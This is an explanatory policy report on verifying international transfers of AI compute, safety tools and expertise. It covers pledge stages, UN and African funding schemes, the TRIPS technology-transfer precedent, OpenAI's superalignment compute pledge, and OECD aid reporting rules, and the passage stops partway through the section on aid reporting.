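# Measuring and verifying international transfers of AI compute, safety tools and expertise

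## What is transferred, by whom, and what a verifier has to establish

International support for AI capacity is computing power, software or skilled help that a provider in one country supplies to a recipient in another, free or below the market price. Governments, technology companies, foundations, development banks and UN bodies all offer it, usually so that countries with few AI chips and specialists can build, adapt or test AI systems themselves. According to *تقرير أممي يحذر*, in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in July 2026 that most states, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models.

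Much of this support comes in kind, as goods, services or people's time instead of money. Providers choose which figures to announce, such as dollars at list price or numbers of people trained, and no common reporting standard covers them. A verifier, meaning anyone who has to record a transfer or judge whether it took place, must therefore first ask what was transferred and how far the transfer has progressed.

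### Compute, safety tooling and expertise

*Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) defines compute as the physical and virtual infrastructure needed to train and deploy AI systems. Its central component is the AI chip, or accelerator, a processor that carries out very many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Neural networks repeat this arithmetic over very large tables of numbers, which an accelerator can do far faster than the main processor of an ordinary computer. The most common type of accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. Compute can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in accelerator-hours. An accelerator-hour is one chip of a named type available for one hour. The type has to be named because an hour on a new chip can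 yield many times the arithmetic of an hour on an old one.

Cloud computing means renting such machines over the internet. The chips stay in their owner's data centre, perhaps on another continent, while the customer logs in, sends programs and data, and receives the results. A provider can therefore give compute either by shipping hardware, which the recipient must house, power and maintain, or by opening a cloud account, often with a compute credit (a voucher, usually stated at list price and often with an expiry date). An inspector can visit shipped hardware, but a cloud account leaves little evidence except records, most of them on the provider's own systems.

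One recent plan for compute support has not yet been carried out. At the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, held by Barbados and the UN on 23 November 2026, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

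Safety tooling means the software, test sets and procedures people use to evaluate, monitor or secure AI systems. In a model evaluation, the tester chooses a set of tasks, runs the model on them under recorded conditions, and scores the answers by a rule fixed beforehand. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) cites a Gates Foundation finding that leading speech-recognition systems have error rates under 6 per cent for English but over 60 per cent for Yoruba, a West African language. A tester with only English recordings would have missed the high error rate for Yoruba. A safety evaluation follows the same steps with different tasks, such as requests for help with a crime, and its results can also differ widely between languages. This is one reason test material in local languages is worth giving. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg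 in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards or an understanding of local context, and not only at the handful of laboratories that build the largest models.

Current AI is the closest large example for tooling. Velasco and colleagues report that governments, philanthropies and technology companies launched it at the Paris AI Action Summit in 2025, with an initial endowment of $400 million to support "public goods" such as datasets and open-source tools. It is unclear how much of that money will go to safety tools, so a verifier could not count the whole sum as support for them.

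Expertise is training, advice and the loan of skilled people. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (UN, July 2025) describes a course that the German Agency for International Cooperation runs for foreign officials. The course has five modules, and participants draft rules for supervised trials of new AI products, tools for assessing the impact of an algorithm, and guidelines for public purchasing. The UN also credits the course with a striking effect on national strategies, which is a different kind of claim from saying that the course took place.

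The three kinds of support depend on one another. An evaluation requires compute, access to the model and someone who can interpret the result. A centre that receives test software without chips or staff may be unable to run it.

### The providers

States provide support through aid agencies, as Germany does, or through their own programmes, such as the United Arab Emirates' AI for Development initiative for Africa. Foundations often work with a government. Velasco and colleagues, for example, list a $7.5 million pledge by Rwanda and the Gates Foundation for a hub to spread AI in health care, agriculture and education. The UN notes that multilateral development banks already fund some AI projects. Several UN bodies provide assessments and teaching, including the International Telecommunication Union, whose AI Skills Coalition has 50 partners. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that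 test advanced models, are much smaller than these organisations but have the scarcest resources, which are evaluation methods and people who have used them.

Companies are the hardest providers to classify because they also invest for profit in the countries they give to. Velasco and colleagues at one point limit "funding commitments" to development aid, development-bank finance and earmarked philanthropic or corporate pledges, and exclude commercial spending on infrastructure. Elsewhere they list Google's $37 million to support AI across Africa in the same sentence as Microsoft's investments of $300 million in South Africa and $1.7 billion in Indonesia. A data centre from which a company sells services at market price is not a gift, even if it benefits the country greatly, and a total that combines gifts with such investments will consist mostly of the investments.

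Some critics doubt that corporate gifts build capacity. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that UN plans rely on private firms for compute and technical expertise, and so risk deepening the dependence on those firms that the UN's own panel warns about. This objection concerns what should count as success, not whether a gift arrived, so a verifier needs to assess the two separately.

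### Five stages from announcement to effect

A transfer can stand at any of five stages. Each describes a different event and calls for different evidence.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence a verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | The provider has said in public that it will give | A dated statement from someone entitled to speak for the provider, with the item, amount and intended recipient |
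| Committed | The provider has bound itself | A signed agreement or approved budget line that names the source of the money or goods |
| Delivered | The recipient can draw on the support | Installation records, an active account, a software handover or course attendance, with the recipient's confirmation |
| Used | The recipient has put it to work | Usage logs, records of computing jobs, test results, work that trainees have produced |
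| Effective | The recipient can do something it could not do before, because of the transfer | A measurement of ability before and after, and grounds for ruling out other causes |

Figures for the same transfer can differ widely. Suppose a company announces $10 million in compute credits for five national testing centres. It signs agreements worth $6 million with three of them. Two open their accounts and receive $4 million in credits. One has an unreliable power supply and lets most of its credits expire, so together they spend $1 million, mostly on a translation service and only a little on safety tests. Nobody has measured whether either centre can now evaluate a model that it could not evaluate before. The company can truthfully publish any of these four figures, and it will be tempted to publish the $10 million.

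None of these numbers can be calculated from the one before it, because each step depends on someone else's actions. The provider can pledge alone, but a binding agreement usually takes two signatures. Delivery depends on customs officers, engineers and account managers, and use depends on the recipient's staff, their electricity and their other duties. The unit also changes, from dollars to accelerator-hours to tests completed to skills. At best, an earlier figure sets an upper limit on a later one, since nobody can spend credits they never received. Free software doesn't have even that limit, because a ministry may download an open-source evaluation tool and use it well although no one pledged it anything.

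The last stage is the least understood. Velasco and colleagues found no published research that systematically examines which ways of financing AI capacity succeed or fail in low-income countries. Effectiveness also depends on the aim. According to Okaz's summary of the UN panel's report, a country that relies on foreign models or foreign cloud services may be able to use the technology without controlling its standards and safeguards. A donated account could therefore help a country run tests without making it more independent, so a provider who claims that a transfer was effective has to state the aim.

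### What the UN says countries need and have been offered

The July 2025 report that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote at the General Assembly's request (A/79/966) is the closest thing to an official account of needs and supply. It divides needs into foundations (compute, data, models and skills) and enablers (national AI strategies and international cooperation). In 2024, 59 per cent of member states had no national AI strategy, and the share was 84 per cent among the least developed countries.

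Guterres divides countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Tier 0, "AI nascent", covers countries with minimal expertise, weak connectivity, little computing power and unstable energy. In tier 1, "AI experimenters", universities or government institutions have basic compute and run early trials. Tier 2 countries, "AI ready", have national data centres or high-performance clusters, and tier 3 countries, "AI-enabled", have national platforms, advanced cloud access and wide use of AI across the economy. Tier 4, "AI developers", covers countries that train their own large models. Tier 0 matters to a verifier because delivered compute is least likely to be used where power and connections fail, and the UN wants to reach these countries first.

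To leave tier 0, a country needs what the UN calls a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". This consists of a minimum level of skills, compute, data and models, together with a national strategy and international collaboration, and it depends on baseline policy and technical conditions for safe experimentation. The UN expects the minimum to be of similar scale in most countries at the start. However, its report does not specify how many accelerator-hours or trained staff a country needs, or which tests it should be able to run. The concept works as a statement of purpose, but it would need thresholds before it could be used to measure effectiveness, the fifth stage.

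On supply, the most useful finding for a verifier is that several providers had announced funding without clearly identifying where the money would come from, and many details remained preliminary. Of the five stages, those sums had reached "pledged" at most. The largest figure in the African context is a $60 billion fund. The UN writes that the Global AI Summit on Africa, held in Kigali in April 2025, "resolved to establish" the fund; Velasco and colleagues write that leaders "proposed" it. Neither verb describes a commitment, but a reader who sees only the number could easily assume the money was already available. The UN calculated that even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, recent announcements might still leave out 48 vulnerable states in other regions.

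Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI in response, with initial commitments of $1 billion to $3 billion. It would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. Governments and philanthropies would supply the core funding, and the report also suggests voluntary gifts from technology platforms of 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. At those rates, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion to $10 trillion of transactions. The plan includes some of what a verifier would want, such as public visibility for contributions and decisions, independent evaluation and a yearly report on results. But its financial reporting would show spending in aggregate, which would not by itself let an outsider trace a particular grant to its recipient.

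The UN suggests handling in-kind gifts separately, through a mechanism that matches offers, such as compute credits or training programmes, with countries that request them. Funders would coordinate on a platform alongside it. Companies could provide services at cost or below market rates and gain access to new markets and talent in return. Matching offers to requests should reduce the number of gifts that nobody can use, but the proposal contains no method for valuing the gifts.

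### Where the fund stands in late 2026

In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, delivered in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, the top of his earlier range, which he said was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. In July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, he said he would "shortly submit" his recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The same day, the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said that the fund would move into the session beginning in September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). As of July, the Assembly had not adopted the $3 billion target.

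In mid-September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still described the fund as something Guterres had called for, and in Bridgetown in November he called it a proposal himself, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reported that the summit's closing declaration seeks about $3 billion in initial commitments but names no donors and contains no firm financial promises. Because this sum is a target rather than a pledge, the fund has not reached the first of the five stages. Guterres, its chief advocate, leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica (2026) noted, so he will not be in office to collect any pledges.

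A parallel scheme, a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building, has moved further. More than 20 member states had nominated centres for it by July, and by November it had 27 centres in five regions. That count is evidence that the centres have joined, but it does not measure how much compute, tooling or teaching has passed between them.

### Overstated support and hidden activity

Verifying transfers is easy to confuse with a more familiar use of "verification" in AI policy, which is checking the risks of AI systems and whether developers keep to agreed limits. In Geneva, Guterres asked for common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of AI systems. OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI should surpass human abilities, and show that their safeguards suffice before crossing each new threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence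 to preserve human control*. Someone would need to check that the parties keep to such an agreement.

A party that breaks such a limit has a strong reason to hide it. OpenAI, for example, says it decided in September 2026 to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models. To confirm a pause like that, an inspector would have to show that no such training went on anywhere, and a single undeclared data centre would invalidate that conclusion. A provider of support, by contrast, wants people to see the gift and, if anything, to overestimate its size. It can value credits at list price, count expired ones, announce last year's pledge under a new name or present a commercial investment as assistance.

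Verifying a transfer is easier in one respect than verifying a limit. The verifier starts from a specific claim, the provider has good reason to cooperate, and if the provider cannot produce evidence for a stage, the verifier records that stage as unproven. Usage logs and site visits can serve both tasks, but the dangerous error in verifying a transfer is accepting declared chips that do not exist, rather than missing chips that were not declared.

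The recipient can also have reasons to misreport. A centre that hopes for another grant may confirm a delivery that was late or incomplete, and may be slow to mention that its machines are idle. It may also be hiding a breach of the agreement, such as using donated chips for an excluded purpose. In that case a verifier of support has to look for concealed activity after all, by the recipient.

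## Deciding what counts as a transfer and writing a pledge that can be checked

A verifier has to decide whether support is a transfer before placing it at one of the five stages. Providers use the word "support" for loans, discounts, free software and product trials, and five tests help to separate them. Under the first two, support counts as a transfer if it crosses a border and is free or below the market price. The verifier uses the other three to describe the transfer by whether it is additional to what would have happened anyway, whether it is for safety or for AI in general, and whether it ties the recipient to the provider.

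### The tests in order

Support counts as an international transfer when a provider based in one country makes it available to a recipient based in another, wherever the machines are. An American company that pays for a Kenyan university's computing account is making a transfer, even if the chips are in Nairobi. A company that ships chips to its own foreign office is not, because it is both provider and recipient.

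The price test compares what the recipient pays with what it would otherwise have paid, and that alternative price is often below the list price. With a loan, the gift is the discount on the interest, not the sum lent. Suppose a government borrows $100 million for five years at 6 per cent when other lenders would charge 9 per cent. It saves $3 million a year, or $15 million over the five years, and still has to repay the $100 million. A lender who announces "$100 million in support" is claiming more than six times the actual gift.

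Additionality is harder to establish. In *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, a study of how rich countries report help to the least developed countries (LDCs), Moon (2008) asks whether a promise led to anything beyond "business as usual". Nobody can observe what a provider would have done without its promise, so a verifier has to look for signs that the transfer would have happened anyway, such as a project that began before the pledge or total giving no higher than in earlier years. Such signs can show that a transfer was not additional, but their absence doesn't prove that it was. The recipient might also have obtained the compute without the transfer. If a ministry would have bought the same cloud time anyway, the transfer frees money for something else but doesn't give the ministry more compute than it would have had.

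The same chips can run a safety test or a translation service, so the verifier should classify support by its purpose. Support counts as safety support if the agreement reserves it for evaluating, monitoring or securing AI systems, or if the recipient exists to do this work. The verifier should record any other support as general AI support and leave it out of totals for safety capacity, even though it may well be worth more to the recipient than a safety grant.

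Support is tied if the recipient must spend it with the provider or with firms from the provider's country. Many gifts in kind are tied to some degree, since a credit for one company's cloud can't be spent on another's. Tying reduces the value of support because the recipient cannot look elsewhere for a cheaper supplier. Suppose the government in the loan example has to spend its $100 million on a package from the lender's country, and a rival would have sold an equivalent package for $90 million. Over five years the government pays $130 million in principal and interest. Buying the rival's package with a market-rate loan would have cost $130.5 million, so the higher price cancels almost the whole gift.

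### Narrow and wide definitions

The main argument for a wide definition is that equipment is of little use without people who can run it. New Zealand, in its reports to the World Trade Organization (WTO), counted physical equipment, skills, documents such as designs, and the production arrangements in which people use a technology. Moon adopted this definition for her study. A wide definition also preserves information that later analysts may want. For example, subsidised loans might pay for more data centres than gifts do, but analysts could not check this if the records omitted the loans.

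The argument for a narrow definition is that under a loose one, providers will count what they were already doing as transfers. Moon calls this definitional "gymnastics". Her own count included support for primary schools, although she concedes that primary education is arguably too remote from technology transfer to qualify. She contrasts her approach with a stricter 2007 analysis by Carlos Correa, who required a credible link between a government's incentive and the outcome.

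A verifier can get most of the benefit of both a wide and a narrow definition by keeping a wide register and publishing a narrow total. The register would list everything that crosses a border below the market price, with the results of the other three tests next to each entry. The published total for safety capacity would include only entries that are for safety and show no sign that they were planned anyway, with tied support on a separate line. This takes more work than a single list, and providers will dispute their entries. The register must also have no grand total, because journalists and ministers would quote that number instead.

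### Hard cases

The table applies the tests to five kinds of support that providers might plausibly announce.

| Case | Crosses a border | Below market price | Additional | For safety | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional cloud credits | Yes | Only the part above the standard offer | Rarely | Only if reserved for it | Yes |
| Export loan for a data centre | Yes | Only the interest discount | Depends on the lender's usual business | Rarely | Yes |
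| Open-source release | Yes, to everyone | Yes | Rarely, for any one country | Depends on the software | Usually not |
| Provider tests its own model in the recipient's country | Only what it leaves behind | Only what it leaves behind | Rarely | Often | Often |
| Staff seconded to a foreign safety institute | Yes | If the home employer pays | If the post would have stayed empty | Yes | Possible conflict of interest |

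Cloud companies commonly give new customers some free credit to win their future business. If any new customer anywhere can get the same $300, that discount is part of the market price for new customers, and a testing centre that accepts it has received no assistance. If a company gives the centre $50,000 in credits, the transfer is the $49,700 above the standard offer, subject to the usual doubts about list prices.

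An open-source release passes the border and price tests, but it has no particular recipient. If 190 countries each recorded the full value of the same program as a gift, the total would count that value 190 times. The verifier can list the release once as a public good and assign nothing to any country unless the developer did something specifically for that country, such as translating the test questions or training local staff. Showing that a country uses the release requires separate evidence.

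When a company tests its own model abroad, the main beneficiary is usually the company. Shadab Khan of the Abu Dhabi research institute ADIA Lab told a forum in November 2026 about an AI model that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Researchers had tested it on more than 70,000 images from people of African origin, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). This kind of check helps patients, because a model can fail on populations missing from its training data, but by itself it doesn't enable any African hospital or regulator to run the next one. The check would become a transfer if the developer handed over the test images and scoring method, or if local staff learned the procedure by carrying it out.

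Secondments come closest to a clear transfer of safety capacity. The host receives skilled work for free if the home employer keeps paying the salary, but if the host pays in full, it has only recruited someone. Independence is the difficult part, because an engineer on loan from an AI company may have to evaluate that company's model, and may go home knowing how the host institute tests competitors' models. The register should therefore name the employer and list any models the person is barred from working on.

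### The UAE's $1 billion for AI in Africa

One of the largest recent announcements consists mainly of export loans. Ghanem (2025) reported in *UAE announces $1 billion initiative to expand AI infrastructure across Africa* that the United Arab Emirates launched the "AI for Development" initiative at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. The Abu Dhabi Exports Office (ADEX), which finances sales by Emirati companies, implements the initiative with the country's aid agency.

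Officials have described the money in different ways. In February 2026 Sultan Al Shamsi, an assistant foreign minister, said in The Standard's *How UAE's Sh130 billion AI initiative could transform African economies* that the UAE was providing it not as "a traditional loan" but as an investment that included technical support and training. In November, an ADEX official said in Gulf News' *Demand tops $1bn for UAE's AI for Development initiative in Africa* that the main tool is buyer's credit. An African customer agrees to buy from a UAE company, then involves its own government, which borrows from ADEX. Both accounts can be true, since the main tool need not be the only one. But a verifier who read only the February interview might record $1 billion in grants and training, when most of the money could be debt.

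The initiative crosses a border, so it passes the first test. Whether it is priced below the market depends on interest rates and repayment terms, which neither Gulf News nor Khaleej Times reported. If ADEX lends at the market rate, the loan contains no gift, although a government that could not borrow elsewhere may still welcome it.

The evidence on additionality is mixed. Mansoor Al Mansoori, who heads G42 International, part of an Abu Dhabi AI group, said in The National's *Adex and UAE are turning AI ambition into action across borders* (2026) that the work in Africa began in Angola in 2021. A project begun that year cannot have resulted from a pledge made in 2025. ADEX also had an ordinary lending business before the initiative. In 2020, its first full year of operation, it committed $136 million to overseas buyers, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. A verifier would need ADEX's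 yearly lending to Africa before and after the pledge to see whether AI loans added to other loans or replaced them.

The initiative covers education, agriculture, health care, energy, the environment and digital infrastructure. None of these is AI safety, though a contract might include some safety work. ADEX deliberately ties the money to UAE companies. It lends to foreign importers of UAE goods and services, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office says the money goes directly to the UAE company once it has delivered. Mohamed Al Suwaidi, who chairs ADEX's executive committee, said at the launch that the aim was "to empower UAE enterprises" to carry out the projects, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *UAE launches $1bn initiative to advance digital infrastructure in Africa*. This is a normal purpose for an export agency, and it is a problem only if someone adds the full $1 billion to a total for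 assistance.

Each of the figures describes something different. The $1 billion from November 2025 is a pledge. It has a date and a speaker entitled to make it, but it names a continent instead of a recipient. A year later ADEX said it had received inquiries worth more than $1 billion from UAE exporters looking for finance. These inquiries measure sellers' interest and do not correspond to any stage of a transfer. ADEX also said that more than 10 per cent of the money, or over $100 million, was "being currently deployed". This could mean that loan agreements had been signed, in which case the money is committed. It could also mean that ADEX had made payments, which would be good evidence that something had arrived, because ADEX pays exporters on delivery. Neither newspaper named a borrower or a contract. Until ADEX publishes some, a verifier should record the $100 million as a claimed commitment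 and delivery as unproven.

### AI 10 Billion

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched a scheme at the Nairobi AI Forum in February 2026 that "seeks to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035", according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank, UNDP and Partners Launch the Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). By October the partners were aiming to coordinate $1 billion a year over the next decade, as iAfrica reported from a statement by the bank. The French version of that statement, in allAfrica's *La Banque africaine de développement et le PNUD accélèrent l'initiative*, uses "mobilising" instead, but neither verb means that the partners will give the money themselves.

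The partners argue that governments, development banks and private investors already have the capital but lack a shared focus. In each country, they plan to analyse where AI could raise productivity, prepare projects until they are ready for finance, and then bring investors together on a platform. They want to start in five countries and reach 20 by the end of 2027, and they are still inviting funders to join. The $10 billion is therefore a target for what others may invest, and it has not reached the first stage. The bank and UNDP may themselves make transfers through the scheme, such as staff time for the country studies, and a verifier could count those once they take place.

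Coordination of this kind can be very useful, but it makes additionality especially hard to judge. A private company that was already going to build a data centre in one of the five countries can present it on the platform, and the investment will then appear among the results. The partners' forecast of new jobs by 2035 also fell from up to 40 million in February to 25 million in October, while the sum of money stayed about the same. A verifier can learn little from either number without knowing which jobs count and how many would have existed anyway.

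### A duty without definitions: Article 66.2 of TRIPS

The WTO has more than three decades of experience with an undefined promise to transfer technology. Its Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), in force since 1995, obliges members to protect patents and copyright. In return, Article 66.2 requires developed countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed members, to help those members build "a sound and viable technological base". The agreement defines neither "technology transfer" nor "developed country". After Haiti asked for information in 1998, a few countries began to submit reports, and in 2003 the TRIPS Council, which oversees the agreement, made detailed reporting compulsory.

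Moon read all 56 reports from 1999 to 2007, about 830 pages, and found 292 separate programmes. For each one she recorded which countries it was meant for, whether it was technical, and whether it involved a transfer of skills, knowledge or technology. Only 90 programmes specifically targeted least developed WTO members, and 64 of those involved technology transfer. Those 64, or 22 per cent of the reported programmes, met the description in Article 66.2.

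Some of the other entries were far from it. Spain reported a database of Spanish-language patents for Latin America, where, as Moon points out, there were no LDC beneficiaries. Australia listed about $300 million for governance programmes without specifying any technological component. Ireland said it was not involved in technology transfer, but argued that meeting people's basic needs helped countries benefit from transfers by others.

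The 22 per cent is a share of programmes, not money, so a workshop counts as much as a large investment fund. Moon could not calculate a meaningful total for funding, because only half the entries had funding figures and many of those figures covered entire aid budgets. The share rises to 29 per cent if the article is read to cover programmes for all LDCs, including those outside the WTO. Programmes for developing countries in general may also have reached some LDCs. But Moon's definition of technology transfer was generous and the countries were describing their own work, so a stricter reader would find fewer qualifying programmes.

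Additionality was the weakest point. Only Sweden claimed a direct link between Article 66.2 and a particular programme. In an update, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (2011), Moon again found little evidence of significant incentives beyond business as usual. The LDC Group (2018), which represents the least developed members, told the TRIPS Council that the reports still did not make clear what the incentives were or whether they led to enough technology transfer.

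Van Weelde, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reflection on the implementation of Decision on Implementation of Article 66.2*, reviewed 708 programmes for 2018 to 2020, more than twice as many in three years as Moon had found in nine. They sorted the programmes into seven fields. In a survey, the LDCs named four of these as their priorities: agriculture, the environment, information technology and health. The other three were intellectual property, business and finance, and education and social sciences. The increase in reported programmes could mean more transfers, but it could equally mean that governments had become better at reporting them.

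Vague wording also makes it harder to hold countries to their promise. By 2008 no LDC had brought a formal complaint under Article 66.2, and Moon thought it was unclear how the WTO would rule on one. At a minimum, she recommended a shared definition that lists what does and does not qualify, comparable measures, a uniform format, and a statement of how each incentive goes beyond usual practice. AI providers could adopt all of these now, before they have years of incompatible reports to reconcile.

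### OpenAI's 20 per cent

The best-known pledge of compute for AI safety is a useful lesson in wording, although it was not an international transfer because OpenAI made it to its own staff. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on alignment, which here means ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

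In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited about half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team had never received anything close to that share, and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". An investigation by The New Yorker, summarised by Tech Brew in April 2026, put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

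These accounts agree, and the team probably received far less than it expected. But an outsider could not have shown that OpenAI broke its pledge, because the pledge lacked several terms. OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had "secured", or specify whether that included chips it had ordered but not yet received. It also set no yearly schedule, and one of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or very little until the fourth year. If the secured compute were, say, 100 units a year, the team would receive 80 units over four years at 20 per cent a year, but only 20 units at 5 per cent. If most of the compute were due in the fourth year, a team that had received 1 per cent after ten months would still be on schedule.

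The pledge also left unclear who would receive the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so it could count compute used for alignment work anywhere in the company. On that reading, the pledge outlasted the team, and its four years run until July 2027. OpenAI didn't specify a type of chip, which matters if the team received the oldest ones, and it didn't promise a report or outside check. The public learned of the shortfall only because insiders, some of whom risked losing their shares in the company, spoke to journalists.

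### A model pledge

Another announcement from the Nairobi forum is closer to being checkable by an outsider. The Embassy of Italy in Nairobi's *Datapoints and Web stats Nairobi AI Forum* (2026) lists 1.5 million GPU hours for 130 African innovators, through partnerships with the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca and the cloud companies AWS and Microsoft. That equals about 171 GPUs running continuously for a year, or an average of about 11,500 GPU hours per innovator. The entry gives a unit, a quantity and a number of recipients, but doesn't specify the type of chip, the dates or each partner's share.

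The following pledge fills such gaps. All its details are invented, apart from the chip, which is a real product.

| Term | Model wording | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One accelerator-hour: one chip, available to the recipient for one hour | Valuing the gift at list price |
| Quantity | 438,000 accelerator-hours, equal to 50 chips for a full year | A percentage of an unknown total |
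| Chip type | Nvidia H100 with 80 GB of memory; the provider may substitute only a faster chip | Delivery on outdated hardware |
| Baseline | The provider gave the recipient 38,000 hours on the same chip in 2026; the total includes their renewal, so 400,000 are new | Announcing old support again |
| Dates | 1 January to 31 December 2027, with at least 30,000 hours in every month | Postponing delivery to the end |
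| Recipient | The national AI testing centre of Country R | Counting use by anyone else |
| Conditions | Free of charge and for safety evaluations only; the centre may test any developer's model, publish the results and buy from any supplier | Hidden tying and diversion to other work |
| Evidence | Monthly usage records that both parties sign, open to a reviewer they choose together; published totals by 31 March 2028 | Reliance on the provider's word or on leaks |

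Providers worried about revealing commercial secrets disclose less by stating an absolute number than a percentage. A competitor who learns that a company gave away 438,000 hours cannot work out its total capacity from that figure, but could do so from "20 per cent" and a usage record. A stronger objection to exact quantities is that needs change. Halfway through the year, the centre may need chips with more memory, or fewer chips and an engineer. The parties can allow for this by agreeing changes in writing and publishing them, so that a reviewer compares delivery with the amended terms.

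The baseline will probably cause the most argument, because it forces a provider to admit how much of a new pledge is old. It would also have helped most with Article 66.2, where Moon had no starting point for measuring change.

Other kinds of support need different units. For expertise, the pledge can state the number of working days, the specialists' qualifications and who pays their salaries. For software, it can name the version, the licence and how long the provider will supply updates. For an export loan, it must give the sum, the currency, the interest rate, the repayment schedule, a market rate for comparison and whether the borrower may choose its supplier. If ADEX published these terms for each loan, anyone could calculate how much of the UAE's $1 billion is a gift.

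## Recording a transfer in the reporting systems that exist

Once a provider and a recipient have agreed terms that others can check, they need somewhere to record the transfer. Four international systems already collect data on support for development. Governments and international bodies report to three of them: the Creditor Reporting System, TOSSD and a UN framework for cooperation between developing countries. The fourth, the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), gives organisations a common format for publishing their own data. Each system can record part of an AI transfer, but a company's gift is hard to record in most of them.

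### The Creditor Reporting System

Most of the large donor governments belong to the Development Assistance Committee (DAC) of the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD and the World Bank set up the Creditor Reporting System in 1967 to track capital flows and debts. It is now the standard source of information about which countries receive aid and for what purpose. Its rules are in the OECD's *Draft updated Converged Statistical Reporting Directives for the Creditor Reporting System (CRS)* (2026), which the committee approved in final form on 28 May 2026.

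Members send preliminary totals each March and a full list of activities by 15 July, both for the previous calendar year. The recipient must be on the DAC's list of developing countries or be an eligible international organisation. Members therefore cannot report a secondment to a safety institute in a wealthy country in this system.

The reporting form has 70 fields. Those for the size of an activity take sums of money or percentages, so a donor that gives 438,000 accelerator-hours has to state their value in money, and the DAC asks for market prices where possible. The donor can mention the hours in the description, but nobody can total them without reading every entry. Secondments are easier to record because the form has a category for the cost of civil servants whom a government sends to a developing country. The form also has fields for whether aid is tied. The DAC treats aid as tied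 unless the donor has clearly specified a wide enough range of countries that may supply the goods, so credits for one company's cloud would normally count as tied.

The form has close equivalents for two of the five stages of a transfer, commitment and delivery. A commitment is a firm written obligation backed by funds. A disbursement, which places resources at the recipient's disposal, corresponds to delivery. The form has no field for a pledge, for use or for effect. Some donors do not track commitments and copy the disbursement figure into the commitment field. They mark these entries with a code, which a verifier should look for.

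It is unclear when a donor should record cloud credits as disbursed. For goods, the DAC prefers donors to record a disbursement when ownership passes to the recipient, but a credit is a right to use someone else's machines. The rules for money are a closer match. Under them, a donor may count funds either when it places them in an account for the recipient or when the recipient withdraws them. In the earlier example, two testing centres received $4 million in credits and spent $1 million. A donor could defend either figure as the disbursement, so it should state in the description which one it used.

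The OECD's staff check that individual activities add up to each country's reported totals. They also use the descriptions to check purpose codes and whether an activity qualifies as aid, and may ask a donor to verify an entry. These checks can catch a wrong code or a missing project, but would not reveal that a centre never managed to log in. The form has no field for the recipient to confirm delivery.

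### Official aid, other official flows, export credits and private flows

The DAC classifies support by who pays for it and on what terms. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Category | What belongs in it | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Official development assistance (ODA) | Government grants and cheap loans that mainly aim at the recipient's economic development and welfare | A ministry buys cloud time for a foreign testing centre |
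| Other official flows | Government support that is too commercial in purpose or too expensive to be ODA | A loan near the market rate for a public data centre |
| Officially supported export credits | Loans that a government export agency makes or guarantees, for purchases from its own country | A foreign buyer borrows to pay for chips and software |
| Private charitable flows | Grants from foundations, charities and other private bodies | A foundation pays for test questions in Yoruba |
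| Private flows at market terms | Long-term investment and lending by private firms | A cloud company builds a data centre and sells its services |

Private sector instruments are another official category, covering loans, share purchases and guarantees for private firms. To count these as aid, a donor has to explain what they provide that the market would not have. For ordinary grants, the form has no field for this explanation, so it does not help a verifier judge whether a gift of compute is additional.

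The recipient's category can determine whether a loan counts towards the aid total. A loan to the government of a least developed or other low-income country qualifies as ODA only if its grant element, the share that amounts to a gift, is at least 45 per cent. To calculate this share, the donor discounts all future repayments at 9 per cent a year, subtracts their present value from the sum lent, and divides the result by the sum lent.

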